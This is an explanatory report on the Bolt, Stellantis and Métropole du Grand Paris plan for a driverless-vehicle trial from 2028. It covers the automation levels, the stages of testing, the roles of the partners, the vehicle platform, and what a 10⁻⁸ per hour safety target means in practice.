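# The plan by Bolt, Stellantis and the Métropole du Grand Paris for driverless vehicles from 2028

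## What driverless service means, and who is involved

On 23 October 2026, the ride-hailing company Bolt, the carmaker Stellantis and the Métropole du Grand Paris announced a trial of driverless vehicles in up to five municipalities north-west of Paris from 2028. The Métropole is the joint authority of Paris and 129 surrounding municipalities. In their joint release, the three partners said they also aim to reach around 30 municipalities and commercial operation by 2030, subject to approvals.

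### Who has to act at Levels 2, 3 and 4

Engineers grade driving automation from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (everywhere, in all conditions). The scale comes from *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, a joint standard of SAE International (an association of engineers) and the International Organization for Standardization. The level depends on how the work of driving is divided between a person and the driving system, meaning the sensors, computers and software that drive the vehicle. Below Level 5, a driving system is designed only for certain roads, speeds, weather and hours, which are called its operating domain. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* gives the examples of a feature for traffic jams on motorways and another for one particular neighbourhood in good weather.

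Suppose a van has a driving system built for ordinary city streets with visible lane markings. It comes to roadworks where cones lead traffic onto the wrong side of the road and a worker waves vehicles through. The developers didn't design the system for this, so the van has reached the edge of its operating domain.

With a Level 2 system, the person behind the wheel is still the driver. The system steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver has to watch the road the whole time, spot hazards such as traffic cones and take over when needed. NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, summarises Level 2 in *Levels of Automation* as "You drive, you monitor." Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee responsible for the standard, said in SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) that a Level 2 driver must be ready to step in with or without notice, for instance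 when something falls off the lorry in front.

At Level 3, the system does all the driving inside its domain, and the person in the driver's seat may do something else. When the van reaches the roadworks, the system issues a request to intervene and keeps driving for at least several seconds, by which time the person should have taken the wheel. As Wendling explained, the vehicle has to handle anything too urgent for that handover by itself. Some Level 3 systems can also pull over by themselves if there is a hard shoulder, but they may not be able to on a bridge without one, so somebody must stay available to take over.

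A Level 4 system does not rely on anyone in the van to take over. When the trip cannot or should not go on, the system must bring the van to what the standard calls a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that lowers the risk of a crash. It might leave the traffic lane and park, drive back to the depot, or stop in the lane. Level 4 therefore guarantees less than the word "driverless" suggests to a passenger. A van that stops in front of traffic cones with its hazard lights flashing still meets the definition, even if its passengers are late and there is a queue behind it.

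The levels also describe what the developers intended the system to do, which the standard expressly separates from actual performance. Calling a vehicle Level 4 therefore doesn't establish that it drives safely enough to be left alone. Road tests exist largely to determine whether it does.

### Testing, driverless testing and paid service

A Level 4 vehicle can be on the road for years before it carries a paying customer. News reports tend to treat three stages of this process as one.

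In the first stage, the driving system drives, but a safety operator, a trained person who can take control, stays on board. Bolt is at this stage in Luxembourg. *Bolt starts self-driving operations in Luxembourg* (Browning, 2026) reports that five vehicles with Pony.ai's driving system were running on public roads in two communes in November 2026, each with a safety operator and none open to the public. Bolt calls this Level 4 operation, which is consistent with the standard's logic because the safety operator is a precaution for the test and not part of the finished design.

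In the next stage, driverless testing, the safety operator leaves the vehicle and the system must handle its own failures with help from remote staff. Companies may run the vehicles empty at first, or with employees or invited passengers. Bolt expects to reach this stage in Luxembourg in 2027 if regulators agree.

Paid public service is the last stage, when anyone in the area can book a ride and the operator charges for it. The operator then has to do things that a test can avoid, such as keeping regular hours, running enough vehicles to keep waiting times short, and helping passengers who have left a bag behind or cannot open the door. The nearest European example is in Zagreb, where members of the public have been able to ride without a driver since August 2026, in a programme involving Pony.ai and the Croatian company Verne (Browning, 2026, *Lucid and Bolt target 25,000 autonomous vehicles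 across Europe*).

The boundaries can blur because a company can carry members of the public, or even charge them, while a safety operator is still in the front seat. News of "first rides" therefore doesn't make clear whether the riders were members of the public, whether they paid, or whether an operator was on board. Accounts of the Paris plan are already ambiguous in this way. *Bolt et Stellantis préparent des véhicules autonomes dans le Grand Paris* (Loupia, 2026) reports that residents could call a vehicle without a driver on Bolt's app from 2028. The partners describe the 2028 phase as an experiment to assess safety, performance and the fit with public transport, and their description gives no date for removing the safety operator.

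The stages also require different permissions. An experimental permit temporarily authorises tests of vehicles that lack the approval needed for regular service. *Automated and Connected Road Mobility* (Idrac, 2025) explained to the French government that the country's authorities assess these projects case by case, under rules meant mainly for prototypes. Type approval officially certifies that a manufacturer may sell a vehicle model for use on public roads. It covers every vehicle of that model, but in France the transport service built around the vehicles also needs a safety demonstration.

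### The companies

Bolt, founded in Estonia, runs an app for booking rides with human drivers and also rents out scooters, electric bikes and cars. It counts more than 200 million customers and 4.5 million drivers in over 50 countries. Its Bolt Autonomous Driving Solutions unit handles driverless projects, and the company aims to have 100,000 autonomous vehicles on its platform by 2035, compared with the five now in Luxembourg. Investors are also an audience for this target, as the chief executive, Markus Villig, discussed plans for a stock-market listing in Euronews' *Will Bolt choose Europe or the US for its IPO?* (2026).

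Stellantis is the carmaker behind Peugeot, Citroën, Fiat, Opel, Jeep and other brands. It contributes the L4-Ready Platform to the Paris project, its name for vehicle bases built to accept another company's Level 4 driving system. It does not supply the driving system itself, and the platform lets it work with several suppliers at once. *Des robotaxis attendus en Île-de-France dès 2028* (Kapela, 2026) reports that, in parallel with the Paris plan, Stellantis announced a French project with Uber, Nvidia and the driving-software company Wayve.

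Pony.ai, a Chinese company founded in 2016, develops driving systems that it fits to vehicles from different manufacturers. It opened a base in Luxembourg in 2024 and was the first company permitted to run scientific tests of autonomous vehicles on the country's roads. Métropole du Grand Paris, Bolt and Stellantis call it only "a potential provider" for the Paris plan, which leaves them free to choose another supplier. Kapela presents Pony.ai as a member of the alliance that will bring the software, but the partners' wording is safer to rely on.

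Nvidia, the American chip company, supplies the project but is not one of its three partners. The driving system would run on Hyperion, Nvidia's computing and sensor architecture for autonomous vehicles, with a safety system called Halos. Bolt has a separate agreement with Nvidia to use Hyperion, and expects to use it also in the vehicles it is developing with the American carmaker Lucid. Changing the driving-system supplier in Paris would therefore not necessarily mean changing the computers.

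### The Métropole and Île-de-France Mobilités

The Métropole du Grand Paris ("the Métropole") covers Paris and its nearest suburbs, with 7.2 million inhabitants. It has spent a decade finding municipalities willing to host trials of new technology, and its president, Patrick Ollier, counts more than 70 experiments. In this project it coordinates the local authorities, chooses which uses to test and oversees the evaluation. The evidence is then meant to inform decisions "by the competent authorities", which in many cases are bodies other than the Métropole.

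People easily confuse the Métropole with the Île-de-France region, a different authority whose territory extends well beyond the suburbs around Paris. Boursorama's *Stellantis, Bolt et Grand Paris veulent lancer des services de mobilité autonome* (2026), for example, names the region as the third partner instead of the Métropole. The mistake matters because the Métropole does not run the buses, trams, metro or suburban trains. Île-de-France Mobilités organises them across the whole region. It is not one of the three partners and has launched its own autonomous shuttle project.

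*Bolt plans driverless vehicle pilot in Helsinki region for 2027* (Browning, 2026) lists the Helsinki Region Transport Authority and the cities of Helsinki, Espoo and Vantaa among Bolt's partners for the Finnish pilot. The transport authority therefore has a say from the start in how the vehicles fit around its services. In Greater Paris, by contrast, the partners promise to work with "relevant authorities". They want the vehicles to fill gaps in the network, on the last kilometre from a station or in the hours when few buses run. Matching timetables or selling a combined ticket would need the agreement of Île-de-France Mobilités, so its absence from the partnership is a weakness for a project with these aims.

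### How a driverless ride-hailing business divides the work

A driver who works through Bolt today supplies the car, drives it, cleans it, refuels it and deals with the passenger. With a robotaxi, a driverless vehicle that passengers book for individual trips, several organisations divide those tasks between them.

| Role | Main work | In the Greater Paris plan |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle maker | Builds a vehicle that can accept the driving system | Stellantis |
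| Driving-system supplier | Provides and updates the sensors, computers and software | Pony.ai, as a potential provider, with Nvidia technology |
| Booking platform | Takes bookings and payments, matches passengers with vehicles | Bolt |
| Fleet operator | Charges, cleans, checks and repairs the vehicles, and puts them into service | No company named in the partners' list of roles |
| Remote assistance | Helps vehicles that have stopped, and their passengers | No company named in the partners' list of roles |

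One company can fill more than one of these roles. Bolt is the obvious candidate for the two that remain open, because it leads the planning of the deployment and intends to own and operate the Lucid fleet. That would be a considerable change for Bolt, which has so far relied on drivers. Charlotte Eisner, who is in charge of commercialising Bolt's autonomous vehicles, told Kapela that the company is ready to invest in up to 33 vehicles to test the service, but needs a clear path to large-scale commercial operation before it goes further.

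The fleet operator's functions under the standard include confirming that each vehicle is fit to go out, switching on its driving system, authorising trips, handling breakdowns and dealing with the police and emergency services. Most of this work happens at a depot or a desk, and it costs money whether or not the vehicles are full.

Remote assistance begins once the system has stopped the van safely at the roadworks and alerted an operator in a control centre, who looks through the van's cameras. Under the EU rules quoted in the French Ministry for Transportation's *Automated road transport systems* (2024), the remote operator "shall not drive" the vehicle, and the driving system continues to perform the whole driving task. French law lets the operator instruct the system to carry out, change or break off a manoeuvre, approve one that the system has proposed, or choose another route. The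 simplest solution for the van is a detour along streets inside its operating domain. If there is none, somebody may have to go to the van. The EU rules allow a person standing within ten metres, with the vehicle in sight, to move it at low speed with a remote control.

Steering the van from the control centre with a joystick would be remote driving, and under the standard's definitions the van would no longer be Level 4. Wendling gave the example of a double-parked car blocking the lane. The vehicle is Level 3 if a person in the control centre drives it around the car, and Level 4 if that person sends instructions and the system carries out the manoeuvre.

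Driverless services need such staff because current systems still cannot handle every traffic situation that a human driver can, according to *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (2026), a paper by researchers from Germany's federal highway research institute, the parts maker Valeo, T-Systems and elsewhere. Remote help is not always enough. Many of the incidents examined in *When Stopping Fails* (2026) involved vehicles that stopped and then needed police, firefighters or other first responders, either to reach the remote staff or to switch off the driving system by hand. The same paper mentions a team of 70 remote operators on duty at any time, but the number of vehicles per operator cannot be calculated without the size of the fleet. The economics depend on that ratio, because a robotaxi business saves its drivers' wages only to the extent that one remote operator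 can serve many vehicles. Each stop at unfamiliar roadworks reduces the number an operator can serve.

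## What was announced on 23 October 2026

Bolt, Stellantis and the Métropole presented their plan at the Assises du véhicule autonome, a national conference on autonomous vehicles that the French transport ministry held in Paris. They call it the Greater Paris Autonomous Driving Living Lab. A living lab is a trial in everyday conditions with ordinary users, and the name suits the announcement, in which the partners said more about what they want to find out than about what they will deliver.

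After some 200 experiments in eight years, the government wanted to move on to commercial services, as Kapela reported in *Véhicule autonome* (2026). The transport minister, Philippe Tabarot, said that autonomous vehicles make sense only if they improve road safety. He wanted them to meet concrete needs, particularly in sparsely populated areas, and he wanted France to keep control of the technology. The government's three priority uses are robotaxis, shuttles and automated deliveries. Tabarot prefers to call robotaxis *véhicules de transport automatisé* (VTA), and the government sees them as a complement to taxis and VTCs, private-hire cars with drivers that people book through apps such as Bolt or Uber.

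The Greater Paris plan fits awkwardly with some of this. Its partners chose a dense urban area, and the driving system may come from a Chinese company and run on American computers.

### Commitments, ambitions and conditions

In their joint release, the Métropole du Grand Paris, Bolt and Stellantis use "will" mostly to describe tasks. For every date or number, they use "planned", "aim" or "ambition".

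| Subject | Terms in the release | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Routes and approvals | The partners will identify routes with municipalities and authorities, and secure approvals | Commitment to do the work; other bodies grant the approvals |
| Vehicles | Stellantis will provide them | Commitment, without a number |
| Evaluation | The initial deployment will have an independent evaluation | Commitment, without a named evaluator |
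| First phase | Up to five municipalities in the north-west, from 2028 | Plan |
| Expansion | Around 30 municipalities by 2030 | Ambition |
| Commercial operation | "Moving towards" it by 2030 | Ambition, subject to approvals |
| Driving system | Pony.ai as a potential provider | Possibility |
| Safety, regulation, data protection | All services must meet the applicable requirements | Condition |

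A trial in a single municipality would be consistent with the announcement's wording, "up to five". By 2030, the partners hope to be "moving towards commercial operations", which could also describe a service still in trials. Their second phase will "assess the conditions for a potential wider deployment", so it is at least partly another study. The size of the expansion is given as "beyond 30" municipalities in the subheading but "around 30" in the text. Thirty would be a little under a quarter of the Métropole's 130.

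The schedule is tight however the dates are interpreted. If the trial begins in January 2028 and "by 2030" means by the end of that year, the partners have three years to run the first phase, evaluate it, obtain further approvals and expand about sixfold. If it begins in December 2028 and "by 2030" means before that year starts, they have 13 months. The evaluation is supposed to inform "any subsequent expansion", so the partners should have its results before they commit to expanding. They could save time by preparing the expansion during the evaluation, but the findings would then have less influence on it.

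Some of this caution is unavoidable, because the partners depend on decisions by other bodies. EconoTimes' *Bolt and Stellantis Target 2028 Start for Greater Paris Autonomous Pilot* (2026) reports that they had submitted the project to the ADACities programme, but mentions no decision on it. The same article says that when Bolt and Stellantis formed their European partnership in December 2025, they set an initial production target of 2029, a year after the Paris trial is due to start. The partners could miss both dates without breaking any promise in the release.

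### How the partners share the work

Bolt has to combine the Stellantis vehicle, the driving system and its own app into a service that suits local needs. The Métropole chooses the uses, so a public body can in principle decide what the vehicles are for. All three partners share responsibility for securing approvals and name no lead applicant.

Villig, Bolt's chief executive, promised "a shared service around local needs". The partners have not said publicly whether this means that passengers with different destinations will ride together. Bolt uses the word "shared" broadly. In the company description attached to the December 2025 release, published by Stellantis, its "shared mobility services" include ordinary ride-hailing and scooter rental. Whether strangers share vehicles in Greater Paris will affect traffic and how many people a small fleet can carry.

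### The trips the vehicles are meant for

The partners list four kinds of journey that the existing network serves badly: the first or last mile to and from a station, travel outside peak hours, trips to employment areas, and trips to major events. Kapela, reporting from the launch, adds travel by older people, which the release does not list. The partners say these gaps remain even as the Grand Paris Express, a set of new metro lines around the city, extends the rail network.

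These uses place different demands on a fleet. Late in the evening, a handful of vehicles could spare people a long wait for a bus. Commuters to an office district travel at about the same time, when the roads are fullest, so a fleet large enough for them would need other work for the rest of the day. Demand at stations also peaks, but over minutes, because a train can set down dozens of passengers at once and each vehicle can take only a few.

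Major events look like the worst match for these vehicles. If Bolt sent all 33 of the vehicles it has offered to a stadium and each carried six people, they would move 198 people at a time, out of a crowd that may number tens of thousands. Police also close streets and redirect traffic around big events, which can take a vehicle outside its operating domain. The vehicles might still help a small group, such as spectators who cannot manage the walk to the station, but that would be a much narrower test than "major events" suggests.

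The partners give no figures for how many journeys fall into any of these gaps. They also do not explain why an autonomous vehicle would fill them better than a minibus with a driver, which the authorities could introduce before 2028. The strongest argument would be cost, since drivers' wages make little-used services expensive, but the trial would have to demonstrate the saving. The Métropole's choice of uses will also limit what can be concluded from the trial, since a successful evening service in one suburb would be little evidence about commuting.

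### Bolt's offer of 33 vehicles

At the launch event, Bolt's Charlotte Eisner gave a maximum of 33 vehicles, the only figure for the size of the fleet. Spread evenly across five municipalities, that is six or seven each, including any that are charging or under repair. Across 30 municipalities, it is about one each. The expansion therefore needs a far larger fleet, and Eisner made that conditional on a clear path to large-scale commercial operation.

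She also said that Bolt offers its suppliers volume. A company that develops a driving system has to recover its costs across many vehicles, and Bolt's customers could keep many vehicles busy. Thirty-three vehicles provide almost no volume, so Greater Paris matters to Bolt mainly as a step towards a larger deployment. The month before, Bolt and Lucid had announced 25,000 robotaxis for Europe, roughly 750 times as many. San Vicente (2026), in *25 000 taxis autonomes en Europe*, noted that the companies had given no budget, firm order or deployment timetable. Both figures are maximums, but the Paris figure is a better guide to Bolt's near-term intentions because Eisner gave it for a first test of a particular service.

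Her condition creates a problem over which decision comes first. Bolt wants to see how it could reach a large market before it pays for more vehicles, while the Métropole wants evidence from the trial before anyone decides on wider deployment. A fleet of 33 may also be too small to supply some of that evidence. Waiting times depend heavily on how many vehicles are nearby, so a small trial could have long waits that a larger service would not. The authorities could publish in advance the results that would justify a larger fleet. Bolt would then know what it had to achieve, without the authorities promising to approve a service they had not yet seen.

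Eisner also called for lighter regulation, which is different from clearer regulation. A company can plan around strict rules if it knows the tests, the deadlines and the authority that decides. Much of what other companies at the conference wanted was this kind of clarity, in particular a route from experimental permits to commercial approval for Level 4 vehicles. According to Kapela, the government promised a single office for applicants and a national approval framework by the first half of 2027. Those measures would make the process clearer but not necessarily the requirements lighter, and Tabarot's insistence on road safety suggests a limit to how far the government would relax them. At the launch, Stellantis presented a very demanding safety target as an indispensable condition of deployment.

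### The Métropole's reasons, and who evaluates

Nathalie Van Schoor, the Métropole's director general of services, said its participation continued a decade of local experiments, in which municipalities measure the effects and then extend what works. She said autonomous mobility now seemed mature enough to include in these experiments, which is a weaker claim than saying it is ready for service. Ollier, the Métropole's president, also tied the project to its artificial intelligence strategy and said that technological progress matters only when residents benefit.

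To establish whether they do, the partners set out five headings for the evaluation:

- operational safety
- service quality and acceptance by users
- effects on mobility, and integration with public transport
- social and environmental effects
- the economic and operational conditions for any future deployment

The headings cover the right subjects but include no measures or pass marks. For service quality, the partners could set a maximum average wait or a minimum share of completed trips. Unless thresholds are set beforehand, almost any result can be used to justify continuing. If few people use the vehicles, for example, supporters can argue that the fleet was too small, even if critics conclude that there is no demand.

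It is also unclear who will carry out the evaluation. The partners promise that the initial deployment "will be independently evaluated", but they also put the Métropole in charge of the evaluation framework. Both can be true if the Métropole hires an outside body, such as a university or research institute. Public authorities often commission evaluations of their own projects, and the Métropole is a more suitable evaluator than Bolt or Stellantis, which both hope to sell something afterwards. But it still has a stake in the outcome, because it submitted the project to a European programme, its president publicly announced the project, and a failure would reflect badly on its judgement.

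The evaluator's independence would then depend on the contract. Even if the Métropole pays, an evaluator would be independent in a useful sense if they could choose the methods, obtain the underlying data and publish without the partners' consent, but not if they received selected figures and had to submit a draft for approval. The partners have published no terms on these points.

The partners' only statement about data is that "aggregated operational data" from the trial will support the evaluation. Aggregated figures are good enough for measuring average waiting times or the number of passengers per trip, and they help protect passengers' privacy. But a trial this small may have no serious crashes to count, so to assess safety the evaluator would need records of individual events, such as a sudden stop or a safety operator taking over, to judge how close each one came to a crash. Vehicle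 data also can't show whether the service drew people from private cars or from buses, so someone has to ask passengers how they would otherwise have travelled.

### What the partners have not named

In their description of the project, the partners do not name the evaluator or any of the municipalities, give a budget or fares, or say whether safety operators will be on board. The reports by Kapela and EconoTimes and *Veículos autónomos chegam a Paris em 2028* (Barros, 2026) do not provide these details either.

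The choice of municipalities matters most for the technology, because their streets determine the operating domain that the driving system has to handle. Driving on a grid of wide avenues around an office district is a different task from driving through an old town centre with delivery vans parked on both sides. Clichy, on the north-western edge of Paris, already has a partnership with the taxi company G7 and the French driving-system developer Milla for a rival service, announced the same day. It is not clear whether Bolt's vehicles will run in the same streets.

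Whether the vehicles carry safety operators affects both the safety evidence and the cost. The term "Level 4" does not specify this, as Bolt's tests in Luxembourg show. Fares affect the evidence on demand, because many people will try a free service that they would not pay for. A popular free trial would therefore be weak evidence of how many of them would pay in 2030.

The Métropole has published such details for another mobility experiment. Métropole du Grand Paris' *Appel à manifestation d'intérêt (AMI) opérateurs autopartage électrique*, a call for operators to run an electric car-sharing trial, specifies a panel of about a hundred users and €75,000 to subsidise their use, up to €750 each. Users pay a symbolic €1 for each day they take a car. The trial is meant to reach older people, young people, families and people in financial difficulty, among others. The terms went before the Métropole's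 council for approval on 30 June 2026, under the item *Projet européen STEER-NWE* (2026).

The comparison is a little unfair, because a car-sharing trial that is ready for operators is easier to price than a driverless one due in 2028. But it shows how much detail to expect before the vehicles arrive, and a similar council item would be a likely place to find the Métropole's share of the cost.

### Errors in the coverage, and news since October

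Several reports made the plan sound more settled than it is. Kapela listed Pony.ai among the partners and treated the project as already part of ADACities. EconoTimes had both points right. The confusion over Pony.ai may come from the Luxembourg project, in which it is a full partner. In the June 2026 release about that project, Stellantis quoted Pony.ai's chief executive, James Peng, on working "together with Bolt and Stellantis". The social-media teaser for Loupia's article mistakenly names WeRide, another Chinese developer, which does not appear in the partners' plan.

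Some coverage also made the partners' figures sound more definite. The summary of Motorionline's *Guida autonoma* (2026) gives five municipalities where the partners wrote "up to five", and 30 by 2030 without the word "ambition". Loupia presented the partners' aims as hopes, but merged two of them into a commercial service in about 30 towns in 2030. The partners state these aims separately, and they could reach 30 municipalities with a service that is still experimental, or begin charging passengers in only a few places.

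The first phase would cover several municipalities in the north-west, so it would take place largely or entirely in the suburbs, and the vehicles are unlikely to serve central Paris in 2028. Paris is only one of the Métropole's 130 municipalities. Boursorama, which mistook the Île-de-France region for the Métropole, also placed the programme in "the French capital".

The news since October has come mainly from Luxembourg, where Bolt had just launched its first robotaxi trials, as Cimino (2026) reported on 5 December in *Les premiers robotaxis de Bolt circulent en Europe*. Barros wrote about the Paris plan again on 2 November but repeated the terms of the original release. The partners next have to agree routes with the municipalities and authorities, so the first solid sign of progress in Greater Paris would probably be a list of the places taking part.

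## The vehicle, the driving system and the safety target

The vehicle most likely to carry passengers in Greater Paris is an electric van already on sale, modified to drive itself. One of the two bases for Stellantis's L4-Ready Platform is its mid-size van, called K0, or eK0 in electric form. Van Reviewer's *Stellantis teams with Nvidia, Uber and Foxconn on new robotaxi push* lists the Citroën Dispatch, Peugeot Expert, Fiat Scudo and Vauxhall Vivaro as models that share this base. Stellantis (2025) chose the Peugeot e-Traveller as the test vehicle when it agreed to work with Pony.ai in October 2025, and said its vans could carry up to eight people.

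Stellantis has changed the other base, which is for smaller cars. The 2025 agreements specified STLA Small, but Stellantis' *Technology & Software* now pairs the van with STLA One, which Just Auto describes as a modular design that supports several vehicle sizes and types of motor through common interfaces. According to Autocar's *Stellantis priming robotaxi-ready versions of One and van platforms*, STLA One is due in 2027, and Stellantis designed it with robotaxi operators' needs in mind.

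The partners have not said which base they will use in Greater Paris. The van is the better guess, because Stellantis is contributing one to the Luxembourg programme, according to the companies' announcement (*Bolt, Pony.ai and Stellantis to launch autonomous mobility testing program in Luxembourg*, WebWire). A car on a base that first appears in 2027 would leave little time for conversion and testing before 2028.

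### Backup brakes and outside software

If the brake assistance or power steering fails in an ordinary van, the driver can still brake and steer by pushing the pedal or turning the wheel harder. A Level 4 van has no driver to do this, so it needs a second way to brake and steer. Stellantis refers to "system redundancies" without listing them. On vehicles of this kind, they usually include two independent means of applying the brakes, a steering motor with two sets of windings and electronics, and two power supplies, so that one blown fuse cannot disable everything.

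The platform also needs an interface for another company's software. Many times a second, the driving system sends the van's controllers a request, such as a steering angle or braking rate. The controllers carry it out and send back the actual speed, wheel angle and any faults. With a stable interface, Stellantis can fit Pony.ai's system to one van and Wayve's to another without redesigning the brakes.

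The two companies still have to agree on what each can assume about the other's parts. If the software plans a stop that an empty van can make but one with eight passengers cannot, the van may crash even though both companies' parts meet their specifications. The partners also have to settle whose sensors the Paris vans will carry. In October 2025, Stellantis described the platform as compatible with advanced sensors. By June 2026, WebWire's *Stellantis, Wayve, and Uber Partner to Scale Robotaxis Globally* described it as having "embedded sensor suites". Pony.ai, however, supplies its own sensors with its software.

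### Trial vehicles before production vehicles

In December 2025, Bolt and Stellantis entered into a non-binding memorandum of understanding with an initial production target of 2029. They planned to have test vehicles from 2026, then move from prototypes and pilot fleets to industrial production (Stellantis, 2025). On that schedule, the vehicles in Greater Paris in 2028 would be pre-production.

In another non-binding agreement, with Nvidia, Uber and the electronics manufacturer Foxconn, Stellantis set an earlier target of 2028 for starting production on the same two bases. Uber plans to begin with 5,000 of those vehicles, initially in the United States. If Stellantis meets that target, it could be producing a van with backup brakes and steering when the Paris trial begins. But Uber's vehicles would use Nvidia's driving software, so a van with Pony.ai's system would still be a different product.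 The Paris vehicles will therefore almost certainly be pre-production models unless the trial slips or Stellantis brings the 2029 date forward.

Passengers may not notice the difference between pre-production and production vehicles, because the body, seats and battery can come from a van in mass production. The difference matters more for the safety evidence, because engineers build pre-production parts in small batches and keep changing them. If Stellantis replaces the brake controller between the 2028 van and the 2029 one, the old controller's record would be of little use in judging the new one. Production vehicles would also have at most two years on the road before the end of 2030, when the partners hope to be moving towards commercial service.

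### A pedestrian steps out

At 30 km/h, the van covers 8.3 metres a second. If a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked lorry 12 metres ahead, a human driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react will travel 12.5 metres, and reach the pedestrian, before touching the brake.

Pony.ai's seventh-generation system, which it is testing in Luxembourg, has nine lidars, 14 cameras and four radars, according to its April 2025 launch announcement. A lidar measures distance with laser pulses and may detect a leg at the edge of the lorry before enough of the person is in view for the cameras to identify them. The radars measure how fast things are approaching. The software combines these signals into a list of objects with their positions, speeds and probable types.

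The software then predicts where each object could be over the next few seconds. The pedestrian might keep walking, stop or step back, and it gives each possibility a probability. It then compares paths for the van. Swerving left might avoid the pedestrian but hit a cyclist, so here the van would brake in a straight line. If sensing, computing and the brakes' response take 0.3 seconds in total, the van travels 2.5 metres in that time. Braking hard, at 7 metres per second squared, it needs another 5 metres to stop, which leaves 4.5 metres to spare.

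If the pedestrian appears 6 metres ahead, the van cannot stop in time, however good its sensors are. The planner has to slow the van down beside the lorry in advance, because someone might be behind it. The van would stop in just under 4 metres from 20 km/h. But slowing to that speed beside every parked lorry will make the van late and hold up the traffic behind it. Pony.ai's engineers have to decide how much the van should slow down for a pedestrian who might be there, and they cannot work that out from a sensor specification.

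If the main computer fails during the braking, a backup controller has to detect that messages have stopped arriving, take over and finish the stop through the second brake channel. A crash in Fremont, California, in October 2021 shows what happens without a good fallback. A Pony.ai test car with nobody in the driver's seat hit a central divider and a road sign after its driving system shut down while the car was moving. Nobody was hurt. According to the recall notice filed with NHTSA, a diagnostic check had wrongly detected a fault. Engineers had included the check as a safety feature, but the car had no safe way of responding to it. California suspended the company's permit for driverless tests, and Pony.ai recalled the software in three vehicles.

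Pony.ai trains its software in two stages, which its technology chief, Lou Tiancheng, described in *小马智行2026年三季度营收2.99亿，同比增长75.2%* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report on the company's latest results. The software first learns basic skills from recordings of human driving. It then practises in a simulator called PonyWorld, where reinforcement learning makes it more likely to repeat choices that turned out well. The simulator is most useful for rare situations, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a lorry, because real driving provides too few examples of them.

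The equipment has also become cheaper and more durable. In S&P Global's *Pony AI's vision for robo-taxis*, Pony AI said its seventh-generation driving kit cost about 70% less than the sixth and that it expected the vehicles to last 600,000 km. A van averaging 20 km/h for 12 hours a day would take nearly seven years to cover that distance.

### What Hyperion and Halos add

With Nvidia's Hyperion architecture, a company like Pony.ai does not have to design its own computers, and carmakers get one layout that several software suppliers can use. Stellantis's agreement with Uber specifies Hyperion 10, whose basic configuration has two Nvidia Thor computers, 14 cameras, nine radars, 12 ultrasonic sensors and one lidar.

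That differs from Pony.ai's current equipment, which has four of Nvidia's older Orin chips and nine lidars. Customers can adapt Hyperion, so Pony.ai may be able to keep its own sensors, but it would still have to move its software to different computers and test it again. The partners have specified Hyperion for Greater Paris without giving a version, so the vehicles there may differ in important ways from those Pony.ai runs in China.

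Halos is Nvidia's family of safety products, which includes chips, software, testing tools and an inspection service. *Stellantis, Wayve, Nvidia et Uber s'allient pour déployer des véhicules autonomes* (Kapela, 2026) describes Halos OS as an operating system based on Hyperion. An operating system for driverless vehicles has to guarantee that braking calculations finish on time and that a fault in one program cannot spread to another. Certifying the operating system can confirm that the computer runs its programs correctly, but not that Pony.ai's planner will choose a path that avoids pedestrians.

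### One failure in 100 million hours

Kapela reported that at the October launch, Anne-Laure Vincke, head of innovation at Stellantis, said the vehicles must reach an error rate of 10⁻⁸ before they can be deployed, which she explained as guaranteeing 100 million hours without the slightest incident.

These are two different targets. A rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour means one failure per 100 million hours on average. If failures occur independently and at a constant rate λ, the probability of having none in t hours is

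$$P(\text{no failure}) = e^{-\lambda t}.$$

With λ = 10⁻⁸ and t = 10⁸, this is e⁻¹, or about 37%. A fleet that met the target exactly would therefore have a 63% chance of at least one failure in 100 million hours. To have a 95% chance of no failures, it would need a failure rate about 20 times lower.

Vincke cannot have meant "the slightest incident" literally. At 20 km/h, a fleet would cover two billion kilometres in 100 million hours. About 11 people die over that distance at the average rate on French roads, and far more are hurt. No driving system has come close to driving that far without a minor incident.

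She introduced the figure as a matter of *sécurité de fonctionnement*, or functional safety, which concerns what happens when equipment fails. The same number appears in ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of vehicle electronics, which at its strictest level sets a target of fewer than 10⁻⁸ random hardware failures per hour. The target applies to failures that violate a particular safety goal, such as "the van must not lose all braking". A van with ten such goals could meet the target for each one and still have a combined failure rate of nearly 10⁻⁷ per hour.

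Engineers show that they meet this target mainly by calculation. Suppose each of two brake channels fails once in 100,000 hours, and the van always stops within a minute of losing one. Both channels would then fail within the same minute about three times in a trillion hours, far below the target. But if 1% of failures disabled both channels, perhaps because their cables run through the same connector, the van would lose all braking once in 10 million hours, ten times more often than the target allows. The result depends on how independent the channels are, so engineers inspect the design and deliberately cause faults to see what else stops working.

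Road testing could not confirm the figure. By what statisticians call the rule of three, a fleet that has had no failures in t hours can claim, with 95% confidence, a rate below 3/t. To claim 10⁻⁸, it needs 300 million hours without a failure. If all 33 of Bolt's vehicles drive for 12 hours every day, they log

$$33 \times 12 \times 365 = 144{,}540 \text{ hours a year}$$

and need about 2,075 years. A single failure would extend this to nearly 3,300 years. Even Pony.ai's worldwide fleet, which had 2,768 robotaxis in September 2026, would need 25 years on the same working hours, and its engineers could not change the design in the meantime. The 10⁻⁸ target is reasonable for brakes and computers, but a trial in five municipalities will provide almost no evidence about it.

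### Crashes in which nothing has broken

A driving system can also make a dangerous mistake when every part is working. For example, the lidar may correctly measure the position of a pedestrian carrying a large wooden board, while the software classifies the person as a road sign. This error does not count towards the ISO 26262 target because it is not a random hardware failure. A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise because a system's design or performance is inadequate for the situation.

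The best-known example is the death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, which more reliable hardware would not have prevented. An Uber test car hit her as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the system had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. It did not predict her path correctly, partly because Uber's developers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside marked crossings. The safety operator was looking at a phone.

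Errors like these are hard to express as a failure rate. A manufacturer can run a thousand brake controllers on a test bench and count how many fail, but the rate of perception errors depends on what the vehicle encounters, such as low sun, wet roads or children in fancy dress, and therefore on where and when it drives. ISO 21448 requires developers to identify the conditions that lead to dangerous behaviour, test the ones they know about and search for others until they can justify the remaining risk, but it does not set a single numerical target.

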